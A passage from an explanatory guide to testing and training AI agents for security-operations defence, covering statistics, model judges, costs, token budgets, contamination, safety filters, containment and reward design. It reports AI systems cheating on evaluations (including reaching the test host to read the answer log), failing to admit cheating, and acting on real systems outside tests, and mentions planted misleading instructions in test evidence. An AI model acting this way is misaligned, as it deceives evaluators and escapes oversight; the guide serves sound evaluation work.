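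Ten runs are therefore far too few to show that an agent is reliable enough to work alone. Even if its true success rate were 94%, the top of the interval, the agent would have less than a one-in-three chance of handling 20 incidents without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester would need about 59 successes in a row.

An interval from ten runs of the accounting firm's main version covers only how the agent handles that version, not stolen passwords in general. When a test repeats each of several incidents, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing incidents at random, with all their runs, and recalculating the score each time. This method, called a bootstrap, prevents 30 runs on three incidents from counting as 30 separate incidents.

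### Rubrics and model judges

A scoring list like *SecRespond*'s checkpoints is called a rubric. It gives partial credit, so testers can see progress on tasks that few models finish. But the scores are only as reliable as the grading, which testers often leave to another model.

A scoring method should first be checked for whether people agree on the marks. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) divided ten hacking challenges into intermediate steps and had two human raters mark each of 60 recorded runs. The raters' average agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper then tested 12 combinations of a model that summarises the long log of a run and a model that judges the summary. The best combination's agreement with the human raters was 0.72, almost as high as the raters' agreement with each other, and marking took minutes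 instead of up to several hours.

When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, scores were below zero whichever model was the judge. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suspect that weak summaries erased or distorted the technical evidence. Missing evidence alone would push agreement towards zero, so a score as low as −0.33 suggests a systematic error as well. Testing only the judge, on good summaries, would not have revealed the problem.

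A judge can also rank answers well and still be too generous. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with three experts on tests of dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. The judge put the results in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. With a pass mark of 70, such a judge would pass work that experts score at about 50. In *SecRespond*, by contrast, the judges were slightly stricter than the human expert, so a tester can't assume which way a judge will err.

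*SecRespond* had one expert mark 60 checkpoints in ten reports each. The expert's and judges' scores were within one point of each other 98% of the time, but one point is a large gap on scales with a maximum of two or three. The small average difference is more reassuring. Any two of the three judges gave identical marks on 72–75% of checkpoints. With only one expert, there is no way to tell how much that person's own marking habits account for the disagreements with the judges.

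Reference material makes judges more accurate. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 chose the better of two answers to open-ended security questions. It agreed with experts in 80% of cases on its own and in over 90% when it had documents that experts had collected. A judge of intrusion reports should therefore receive the ground truth, including the innocent explanation for each harmless alert.

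The accounting firm could calibrate its judge in five steps:

1. Have two experts independently mark about 50 reports, including some that are well written but wrong.
2. Rewrite any rubric item on which the experts often disagree.
3. Compare the judge with the experts item by item.
4. Correct any steady difference, then check the correction on reports that played no part in calculating it.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge, the rubric or the kind of incident changes.

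The fourth step needs a separate correction for each measure. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers a different use of AI, found that simple corrections worked well for some measures and subject areas but not for others.

Examples graded by experts can also guide the judge directly. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes how Irregular scores FrontierCyber, a test of attackers on real systems. Automatic checks confirm facts such as a captured secret, experts decide matters of judgement, and a scoring agent compares transcripts with the graded examples.

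Even accurate marking can give a high score to a report that nobody can use. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a good SOC report. Their criteria start with a clear conclusion, concrete, prioritised next steps, and the effect on customers or the business. Technical points, such as accurate facts and the cause, come after these.

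Suppose a report on the accounting firm's intrusion lists all nine visible actions with the right records and ATT&CK techniques, but mentions only on page six that a second stolen account is still active. A rubric that counts findings would give it nearly full marks, but a manager who stopped reading on page two wouldn't know to disable that account, and the attacker would still have access. The separate planning score in *SecRespond*, where GPT-5.5 did much worse than on detection, catches part of this problem. A more direct test is to give the report to an analyst who hasn't seen the incident and check whether she disables the right accounts within ten minutes.

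### Measuring cost as well as success

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compares what models achieve for a given amount of money in attack and in defence. It uses the 39 puzzles of Cybench for attack and the first edition of Boss of the SOC (BOTS) for defence. BOTS is a public competition from Splunk in which players search logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company.

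The defensive test has 31 questions worth 10,300 points. A wrong answer reveals a hint, which lowers the points still available. Each model attempted every question three times, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. For 23 questions, it received the answers to earlier ones. The costs include the model and paid lookups, such as $1.29 for a website's ownership history, but not the log servers or an analyst's time. As a control, the researchers gave some models the questions and earlier answers without any tools or logs.

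| Model | BOTS points earned | Cost per 1,000 points | Tool calls | Points without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $2.98 | 603 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $3.55 | 1,567 | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | $4.70 | 1,357 | 77.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $3.52 | 309 | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $6.76 | 1,481 | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | $5.79 | 4,450 | no result |

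Opus 4.8 earned the most points at the lowest cost per point. But it could earn three quarters of the points without seeing any logs, probably in part because the competition has been public for years. A model that remembers an answer needs fewer searches, so memory makes it look efficient as well as skilled. Fable 5's results are better evidence of investigative skill, since its score rose from 20% without tools to 88% with them and it made the fewest tool calls.

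The differences between the models are also uncertain because the test has only 31 questions. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 27.4.

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra money helps attackers more than defenders. They replayed finished runs and counted any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. Opus 4.8 gained 19 percentage points on Cybench when allowed to spend more than that, but only 3 on BOTS, where it already scored 91%. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 3 points on Cybench and 7 on BOTS.

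The researchers also doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit on BOTS to $4.20, which raised its score by only 0.9 points. Its total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, so the agent hadn't been short of money. Some of its runs ended at a separate limit of 250 messages. The researchers' explanation is that defence depends more on choosing the right searches than on making many. DeepSeek's 4,450 tool calls fit that explanation, but there is little evidence for a general difference between attack and defence.

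Cost per solved case can mislead on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved Cybench puzzle, $0.42, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and refusals cost almost nothing. Its success rate was 9%. After the researchers' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, Sol's success rate on Cybench rose to 87%, but its BOTS score fell from 91% to 79%. The other two GPT-5.6 models also lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS. These drops are larger than the gap between first and fourth place in the table. The researchers don't attribute the change to verification alone, because OpenAI's systems may have changed in the ten days between the runs.

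The published costs per point are probably about three times too high for a single attempt, because they seem to be the cost of all three attempts divided by the average points from one. On Cybench, for example, one pass through 39 puzzles at $2.10 each could cost at most $81.90, but Opus 4.8's recorded cost is $94.58. Correcting this would not change the ranking.

On that reading, Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per attempt on BOTS. If an analyst who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each answer, each check costs $5, about 16 times as much as the attempt. The accounting firm should include the cost of checking in its cost per solved case, and might save money with a more expensive model whose answers are quicker to verify.

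### Comparing models with people

A model that contains 80% of attacks may be better or worse than the people who do the job now. A human baseline can answer that question if it specifies three things:

- **Who took part.** The practitioners whom Okada and colleagues interviewed had between two and 23 years of experience, so "security professionals" is too vague. A tester should give the number of people, their jobs and how well they know the kinds of log in the test.
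- **What they could use.** People and models should have the same logs, permissions and reference pages. If analysts normally work with an AI assistant, the baseline should include a group that has one.
- **How long they had.** Both should face the same deadline, and people should get practice time beforehand so that the test doesn't measure how quickly they learn an unfamiliar search tool.

Training exercises give a rough idea of how fast human defenders are. Cyberbit (2026), a company that sells such exercises, published results from more than 1,600 team exercises and training cycles between January 2025 and June 2026. Teams took a median of 62 minutes to detect the attack and another 71 minutes to first respond. The attack on the accounting firm lasts 50 minutes, so a team that took 62 minutes to detect it would do so 12 minutes after it ended.

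Cyberbit sells products meant to make teams faster, so it benefits when they look slow. It also doesn't say in its announcement when timing starts, and a team can respond to an attack without containing it. Median detection times ranged from 23 to 169 minutes across organisations and types of exercise, so an agent that takes 45 minutes could look much faster or much slower than people, depending on which median it is compared with. Cyberbit also reports that 13 of 18 teams detected attacks faster in later rounds of similar difficulty. The 95% interval for that share is 49% to 88%, so practice probably helps, but chance could explain the result.

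The firm would learn more by testing its own analysts on its own scenario. In its trial, two of three analysts contained the attack in time, which is consistent with a true success rate from 21% to 94%. Testing 12 more analysts for one attack night each, at $800 a night, would cost $9,600. If ten of the 15 analysts succeeded in total, the range would narrow to 42–85%. That is still wide, but an agent that contained only a quarter of the attacks would then be clearly worse than the firm's own staff.

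## Running the test so that the score can be trusted

More runs narrow the uncertainty around a score, but they don't correct a score that is wrong for other reasons. An agent looks worse than it is if it runs out of tokens or hits a safety filter, and better than it is if it has memorized the attack from its training data or finds the answer key.

### Six steps for every model

1. Fix the versions. Record the exact model version, the scaffold's code, the saved copy of the network and the rules that raise alerts. A developer can change a hosted model's filters without changing the model's name, so test all the models in the same week and rerun one of them at the end. If its score has moved by more than chance would explain, the comparison is unsafe.
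2. Choose the scaffold. Researchers comparing models should give them all the same one. A buyer should test each product with the scaffold that customers get.
3. Set limits on tokens, time and money, and log which limit ended each run.
4. Repeat the runs until the range is narrow enough for the decision. AISI has released optstop, a free tool that adds runs where a result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.
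5. Read the transcripts, which are the full records of what each agent wrote and did.
6. Publish the conditions, including dates, versions, scaffold, limits, number of runs, internet access, whether filters were on, and how many runs the tester excluded and why.

Testers are most tempted to skip the fifth step. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. If the accounting firm's log search returned an error for every query about the file server, the agent would miss the upload, and testers would need the transcript to find out why.

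### How the budget changes the score

A low token limit can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases that estimate for the best models from about two hours to 14. Newer models also gain more from a high limit than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so a tester who keeps an old limit will underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

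A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

High token limits are affordable for a single run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens and a maximum below $60. But each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the score, so going from 40 to 80 million tokens helps about as much as going from 10 to 20 million while using four times as many extra tokens.

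These cyber results come from offensive tasks. There is less evidence from defensive tasks, and it suggests smaller gains. Scores on ExCyTIn-Bench mostly levelled off after 15 turns. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on the BOTS log searches added less than a point, and a fivefold increase added about two points to Codex's score on PatchBench. None of these tests included an increase close to AISI's twentyfold one, so they can't rule out gains from larger increases.

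AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, but an investigator who has found nine of an attacker's twelve actions gets no signal that three are missing. That would explain the plateau on log searches. It explains the PatchBench results less well, since Codex could build and run its patches, though perhaps the wrong patches passed every check it ran.

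*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that a flat curve can also come from the test's own rules. DeepSeek's 250-message limit may have had that effect. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem when it ran ExploitBench, a test of attackers, on Claude Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that it raised the time limit from five hours to 12 so that the model would reach the 300-turn limit first. It also ran a version that prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Opus 5's average rose only from 9.6 to 10.1 of 16 steps, but the same prompt might help more in threat hunting, where several models stopped with queries left.

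To choose a limit, AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several budgets. The tester can run each attempt once at the highest limit, record when it succeeds, and work out what lower limits would have produced. For the accounting firm's log-reading assistant, 20 invented runs might give:

| Limit per run | Solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 of 20 | $20 | $10 |
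| $5 | 12 of 20 | $60 | $5 |
| $20 | 13 of 20 | $170 | $13 |

The $5 limit is the most economical, but the $20 limit may be the better choice. It solves one more incident for an extra $110, which is a small cost if that incident involves clients' tax records. The agent that isolates machines at night is limited mainly by time. It has 25 minutes between the alert and the upload, and any tokens it uses after that can't prevent the loss.

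### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Public attack recordings and write-ups of old incidents may be in a model's training data. Testers have four main ways to limit the effect:

| Method | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming machines, users and addresses | Makes memorised answers useless | The model may still remember the order of the attack's steps |
| Keeping the test private | Keeps the questions and solutions off the web | Outsiders can't check the test, and a hosted model's developer receives the questions |
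| Using fresh incidents | Uses attacks that happened after the model's training | New incidents may be harder or easier than old ones, and they soon become old |
| Pinning a snapshot | Gives every model the same versions on the same date | Write-ups that appear later can help later models |

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses the last method to test attackers on real phones, databases and other systems. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Each challenge fixes the system, the goal, and the model's starting access, tools and budget. A snapshot records these, along with the scoring rules and the date. Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time, because a flaw that was secret in June may be public by September. Some challenges deliberately use old versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels them separately because they test a model's ability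 to exploit flaws rather than discover them.

A defensive benchmark built on recorded logs also needs a date, because the logs stay the same while public discussion of them grows. Anthropic gives Opus 5's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, ten months after ExCyTIn-Bench appeared. A high score from Opus 5 on that benchmark would therefore be weaker evidence of skill than the same score from a model trained before the benchmark came out.

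Testers can also measure memory directly by withholding the logs, as in the BOTS study's control. This takes little effort and works for any benchmark with short answers. For a hunt, testers can compare scores on the original recording and on a renamed copy. A large drop on the renamed copy suggests memory, provided the renaming didn't break the links between records.

Besides altering a published incident, the accounting firm should keep the scenario private and hold back one or two attack nights to test next year's models.

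### Telling a shortcut from a solution

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. In this July 2026 study, a language model read the full record of each run and flagged possible cheating. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found.

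Every model tried to cheat in some runs, though none was prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates include only detected attempts, so the true rates are probably higher, but not every attempt succeeds. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in those results. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so a tester can't assume that a more capable model will follow the rules.

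Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. This is a reason to be cautious about ExploitGym, another offensive test in Anthropic's system card, because the model under test also judges whether its exploits used the intended flaw. The benchmark's researchers validated this kind of judge against runs that experts had checked, but a judge from another developer would be safer.

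Reviewers should compare each suspicious action with the written scope and rules, not with the solution that the designer had in mind. Three runs at the accounting firm show the difference:

- The agent notices that the payroll clerk's account is sending out-of-office replies while someone is signed in to it, and isolates her laptop. The designer never thought of this clue, but the solution is legitimate.
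- The agent isolates a laptop because its clock is an hour off, a mistake that the designer made only on the attacked machine. The agent has broken no rule. The scenario is at fault, and the firm should correct the clock and repeat the run.
- The agent gets into the computer that runs the test and reads the attack script's log. That computer is outside the agent's scope, so this is cheating.

A person should read every run that the monitor flags and a random sample of the others, since the monitor misses some cases.

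The tester also has to decide how to score runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent contains the attack without cheating in 12 of 20 runs, cheats in three and fails in five. Its success rate is 75% if cheating counts as success, 71% if the tester drops those three runs, and 60% if they count as failures. Dropping them assumes that the agent would have done as well in those runs as in the others, but it may have cheated because it was stuck. AISI's *Incident Report* says there is good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. The firm should therefore report 60% along with the three cases of cheating, and confirm before the test that every scenario can be solved within the rules.

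### When a filter causes the failure

Developers add filters to stop attackers from using their models, but these filters can also block defenders. In Opus 5, one detector monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a second model, which helps determine whether to block them. The filter allows a search for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is how most commercial software reaches customers. If the accounting firm wanted to know whether the attacker could have used a flaw in its closed-source remote-access software, the filter would probably block the search.

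Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests when customers' software called it directly, and 0.47% on the claude.ai website. The requests covered 16 sensitive subject areas, and Anthropic tested without the extra filters that customers face, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a SOC would be blocked. Anthropic also sampled real security-related traffic and had a model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Claude Fable 5's did.

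Even a low rate of wrongful blocks can stop many long investigations. If a filter wrongly blocked one step in 200, independently of the others, an agent that took 200 steps would have a 63% chance of being blocked at least once.

Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests with the filters off, which is right for measuring what the model can do but doesn't show what a customer will get. The firm would ideally run both versions. These are invented results for 20 incidents:

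| | Solved | Failed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Filters on | 11 | 3 | 6 |

The model solved 11 of the 14 incidents in which nothing blocked it, although a score of 55% with filters on would make it look mediocre. The firm might do best to apply for an exemption, such as the one Anthropic offers through its Cyber Verification Program, instead of looking for another model. It should then repeat the test, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on BOTS after its testers passed OpenAI's verification.

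Most testers can't switch the filters off. They should count blocked runs as failures in the main score, because a blocked agent doesn't contain the attack. They should also publish the number of blocked runs beside that score. The percentage of unblocked runs that the agent solves is only a rough estimate of the model's ability, since the filters may block the hardest incidents more often.

### Containing the test

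The Indian Express reported that in 2026, agents in tests by AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic acted on real systems outside the tests. Defensive tests need containment too, because many include an attacking agent and give the defender administrator privileges.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a redesign of the evaluations and their environments. AISI then resumed most of its testing. It had already said that staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and that designers should assume a capable model may go beyond its task and should limit the possible harm in advance.

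Developers have taken similar steps. Anthropic's monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company no longer relies on sandboxing alone and combines it with virtual machines, network barriers and monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's agents now use stored copies of web pages.

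These safeguards make a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Defenders also lose access to the latest information, since a stored copy of the web won't include a flaw that a vendor announced that morning. The designer can write pages about the scenario's invented attacker and add them to the copy, along with enough irrelevant pages that a search doesn't give away the answer.

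Monitoring can also distort the score. A defender that scans its own network for a hidden attacker may look like an agent probing the limits of its test. If the monitor stops that run, the agent gets a failure unrelated to its skill, so a person should review every run the monitor stops.

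## Using the same environments to train models

An environment that runs an attack, records what an agent does and scores the result can also be used to train the agent by reinforcement learning. Scoring faults matter more in training than in testing. For example, *ExCyTIn-Bench* has a rule that accepts two candidate answers. This adds at most a few points to a test score, but a model trained on that score would probably learn to submit two candidates every time.

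### From a test to a training environment

The accounting firm's five attack nights are enough to compare models, but a model in training could soon memorise them. Suppose the firm wanted 2,000 scenarios, with eight attempts at each and five passes through the whole set. That makes 80,000 attempts, which changes the design in four ways:

- **Resets.** Every attempt has to start from a known state without anyone restoring it by hand. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training defenders, replays a scenario exactly from its seed, the number that fixes all its random choices.
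- **Variety.** Nobody can write 2,000 scenarios by hand. NetForge RL generates its networks by program. The threat-hunting benchmark of Chona and colleagues also generates its campaigns, and it already uses Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning.
- **Fast scoring.** At $5 for an analyst to check each attempt, scoring by hand would cost $400,000. A program that compares the agent's findings with the answer key costs almost nothing.
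- **Graded difficulty.** The model needs scenarios that it sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, so the designer has to be able to make them easier or harder.

The machines also have to be cheap. A night on virtual machines costs $36, so 80,000 nights would cost about $2.9 million. The firm would therefore train on recorded logs or in a simulator, and keep the virtual machines for the final test. A simplified version of NetForge RL runs 250,000 steps a second on an ordinary processor, but a defender may learn habits there that fail on real machines. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with researchers from academia, industry and government, sets out a framework for examining how a training environment's interface relates to real systems.

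### The training loop on a log investigation

A common method called GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, compares several attempts at the same task. On a log investigation it works like this:

1. The environment loads a set of logs and hides the answer key.
2. The model investigates the same logs eight times. Because its choices are partly random, the attempts differ.
3. A program scores each attempt.
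4. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. It then adjusts the model so that the choices in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The environment loads the next scenario.

If all eight attempts earn the same score, the fourth step has no score differences to use. A model that solves a scenario 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups, and nearly all that computing time is wasted. No run by any model in Chona and colleagues' benchmark found every malicious event, so those models would have learned nothing from a reward given only for complete hunts.

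A trainer can give partial credit, or start the model on short logs with a helpful alert, then remove this help as the model improves. *OpenSec* sorts its incident-response scenarios for this kind of training, and includes evidence containing instructions planted to mislead the agent.

### How the weights decide what the model learns

A simple reward for the accounting firm's log-reading agent is:

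reward = malicious records flagged − *w* × harmless records flagged − *d* × healthy machines isolated

During log replay, the program counts the isolations that the agent requests. Suppose one training scenario has 1,000 records, 40 of them malicious, and 30 machines, two of them compromised. The last three columns show the reward under different weights:

| Behaviour | Malicious records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Healthy machines isolated | *w* = 0.01, *d* = 0 | *w* = 0.2, *d* = 2 | *w* = 1, *d* = 10 |
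|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags and isolates everything | 40 | 960 | 28 | **30.4** | −208 | −1,200 |
| Investigates, with some mistakes | 30 | 20 | 1 | 29.8 | **24** | 0 |
| Reports only what is certain | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

Each pair of weights has a different winner. Leaving isolations aside, flagging a record increases the expected reward when the chance that it is malicious exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). This threshold is about 1% for the first weight, 17% for the second and 50% for the third. Since 4% of the records are malicious, flagging every record increases the expected reward under the first weight. The firm can choose *w* by asking how many false alarms its analysts would accept to catch one more malicious record. If they would accept five, *w* is 0.2.

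The penalty for false alarms is especially important because models already tend to overreact. *OpenSec* tested four frontier models on 40 episodes each and found false-positive rates of 45% to 82.5%.

Very large penalties cause a different problem because they pull down the average score that each attempt is compared with. Suppose a group has four attempts, one for each of the three behaviours in the table and one that reports nothing. Under the middle weights they score −208, 24, 10 and 0, an average of −43.5. Reporting nothing is then far above average, so training encourages it. If the designer sets a minimum score of −20, the average rises to 3.5 and reporting nothing is below average.

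### One goal or many penalties

Simulators often calculate a defender's reward by adding up many penalties, as the second CAGE challenge does. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared such rewards with simpler ones, training 25 defenders for each reward and setting. The defenders were small programs trained from scratch, not language models.

On abstract networks of two to 50 machines, defenders trained with many penalties had an average of 6.2 machines compromised. The best simple reward lowered that average to 2.0. It gave one point when no machine was compromised, subtracted one when all were, and gave nothing otherwise. A reward that only punished the loss of the whole network did worst, with an average of 10.3. Defenders receive that penalty less often as they improve, so they have less to learn from.

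The advantage was much smaller in a version of the second CAGE challenge. Defenders trained with a simple reward for keeping the attacker contained had 1.29 compromised machines on average, compared with 1.41 for those trained with the standard penalties. In the worst 5% of episodes, the simple reward led to more compromised machines, 3.11 instead of 2.02. The attacker also disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03, but gained administrator rights on business servers 1.3 times instead of 21.8. Defenders trained with the simple reward used Restore less often, even though that reward didn't penalize using it.

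Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied to the goal, but a company that cares most about one critical server might reasonably prefer the standard penalties. The researchers also recommend varying whether the attacker or the defender moves first. On the 50-machine network, a defender trained with the best reward left about one machine compromised when the order was fixed and 18 when it was random.

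The finding may not carry over to log investigations. Bates and colleagues point out that their episodes start with a clean or nearly clean network, so a defender immediately earns points just by keeping it that way. An investigator starts with no findings and may need partial credit to learn anything.

### Training results on defensive tasks

*ExCyTIn-Bench* tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. This is a simpler method than reinforcement learning. The paper trained GPT-4o on 253 successful investigations by four OpenAI models and kept two of the eight attacks out of the training.

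After fine-tuning, the average score across all eight attacks hardly changed, rising from 0.293 to 0.298. On the two unseen attacks it fell, from 0.293 to 0.241 on one and from 0.364 to 0.091 on the other. The second drop amounts to three questions out of 11. Over both attacks, which have 93 questions, the score fell from about 0.30 to 0.22. This suggests that the model learned behavior specific to the training attacks, but one training run on so few examples can't show that fine-tuning generally fails.

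*Continual Learning, Not Training* (Jaglan and Barnes, 2025) used the same benchmark without changing the model. In its system, ATLAS, GPT-5 monitors GPT-5-mini's investigations, comments on its mistakes and writes notes on the lessons. GPT-5-mini receives the relevant notes before later questions. The advice in one set of notes was to list the available logs first, then search three particular tables and check that the answer appeared in the results.

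ATLAS solved 54.1% of 98 questions about a ransomware attack. GPT-5-mini alone solved 33.7% in Microsoft's published results and 40.4% in Jaglan and Barnes's own run, which covered only 47 questions. But GPT-5 helped ATLAS throughout, so the gain doesn't show what the smaller model could do with the notes alone. ATLAS's success rate barely rose with experience, from 52% on the first 25 questions to 53% on the last 38, but the average number of tokens it used per question fell by a third.

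The better evidence comes from a different attack, a phishing campaign. Jaglan and Barnes froze the notes, removed GPT-5, and gave GPT-5-mini 100 questions about it. The model answered 41 correctly, compared with 28 in Microsoft's results. The 13-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 26. Some of the gain may come from differences in setup, since Jaglan and Barnes's own baseline on the ransomware attack was seven points higher than Microsoft's. They also counted any score of at least 0.4 as a success, and an answer can reach that with only the last finding before the correct one. Jaglan and Barnes work for Arc Intelligence, whose software they were testing, so an independent run with a fresh baseline would be valuable.

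Reinforcement learning has raised scores on knowledge tests. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a small security model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's score rose by 5.8 points to 75.3% on CTIBench's root-cause questions and by 9.7 points on matching malware to ATT&CK techniques. It fell by 2.4 points on a test of general security knowledge. Scores on two general question-answering tests rose by 36 and 45 points, so the training may mainly have taught the model to reason through a question and answer it properly. The tests don't show whether the model became better at investigating a network.

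*Antares* (2026) applies the method to tool use. It first trains compact models on examples, then uses GRPO to improve how they search a program's source code for the location of a vulnerability.

### Keeping training and test scenarios apart

A random split of the questions would inflate results like these. Suppose each attack has ten questions and the designer randomly assigns a fifth of all questions to the test. For a given test question, the chance that none of the other nine about the same attack end up in the training set is about one in two million. The model will almost always have trained on the same attack, and may have memorized which account the attacker stole.

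The *ExCyTIn-Bench* researchers reduced this problem by comparing the paths that connect each question to its answer. They generated many random splits and kept the one whose training and test paths shared the fewest links. (One passage in their appendix says they kept the highest overlap, which is evidently a slip.) Even so, two questions can share no links and still concern the same attacker on the same night. A stricter test holds out something larger:

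| What the designer holds out | Example for the accounting firm | What success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Attack family | Train on stolen passwords, test on a malicious software update | The model can investigate methods it has not practised |
| Network | Test on a company with different machines, users and routines | It has not just memorised one company's habits |
| Data source | Train on Microsoft's logs, test on another vendor's | It can work with unfamiliar tables and field names |

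ATLAS's phishing test held out an attack but not the network or the data source. Both attacks took place at the same fictional company, so notes about useful tables would help with either one. That is fine for a company that wants an agent for its own logs, but the test gives little evidence of how the agent would do elsewhere.

Generated scenarios need the same care. Chona and colleagues' simulator builds every campaign from the same 106 recordings, so a designer who trains a model on it should divide the recordings into training and test sets before generating any campaigns, and keep near-copies of the same method in the same set. Otherwise the test will contain attacks from the training set under different names.

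The designer should report the model's scores from before and after training for each kind of held-out scenario, and keep another set of scenarios unused until training ends. Choosing the best of 20 training runs by test score would also leak information, even if the model never saw the answers.

### Whether to train for defence at all

Training that helps defenders may also help attackers. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how the company deliberately improved Claude's ability to find, analyse and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this allowed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to match or beat Opus 4.1, a larger model released two months earlier, at finding flaws in code and at other cyber skills. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic acknowledged that the skills were dual-use and said it had tracked basic penetration testing as well as finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

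The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better at spotting security flaws* reports that Claude's rate of finding new vulnerabilities on CyberGym rose from about 2% with Sonnet 4 to 5% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was also a generally better model, so the comparison can't show how much the security training contributed.

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes the model's cyber skills to general improvements. With its safeguards off, Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. An early version of Opus 5 completed AISI's range The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. A model can therefore become a capable attacker without deliberate security training, although targeted training might have made Opus 5 more capable still.

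The ability to find flaws and the ability to exploit them can also improve at different rates. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 made progress on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 produced only four complete exploits, while Mythos 5 produced 13. A developer might therefore be able to improve a model's ability to find and repair flaws more than its ability to exploit them. The strong correlation between attack and defence scores in CyberArena doesn't show whether this is possible, because it compares different models rather than the same model before and after training.

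Researchers could test directly whether defensive training makes a model better at attacking by training one copy of a model on defensive tasks and another on an equal amount of unrelated programming, then giving both the same attack tests. They should do this separately for each defensive skill, because practice at sorting alerts probably helps an attacker less than practice at finding flaws, and practice at writing detection rules could teach a model what to avoid when attacking.

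NetForge RL trains attackers and defenders against each other, which gives the defender a harder opponent but also produces a trained attacker. That attacker learns on simulated networks, which limits what it could do elsewhere. A developer who used the same method to train language models on real operating systems would need to secure the attacker as carefully as any other dangerous model.

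## How frontier developers and government institutes use the results

Developers test a model's cyber skills before releasing it because training a model to defend networks can also make it better at attacking them. They publish the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 11 cyber tests, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports eight. None of these 19 tests measures how well the model investigates an intrusion, writes detection rules, responds to an incident or repairs code.

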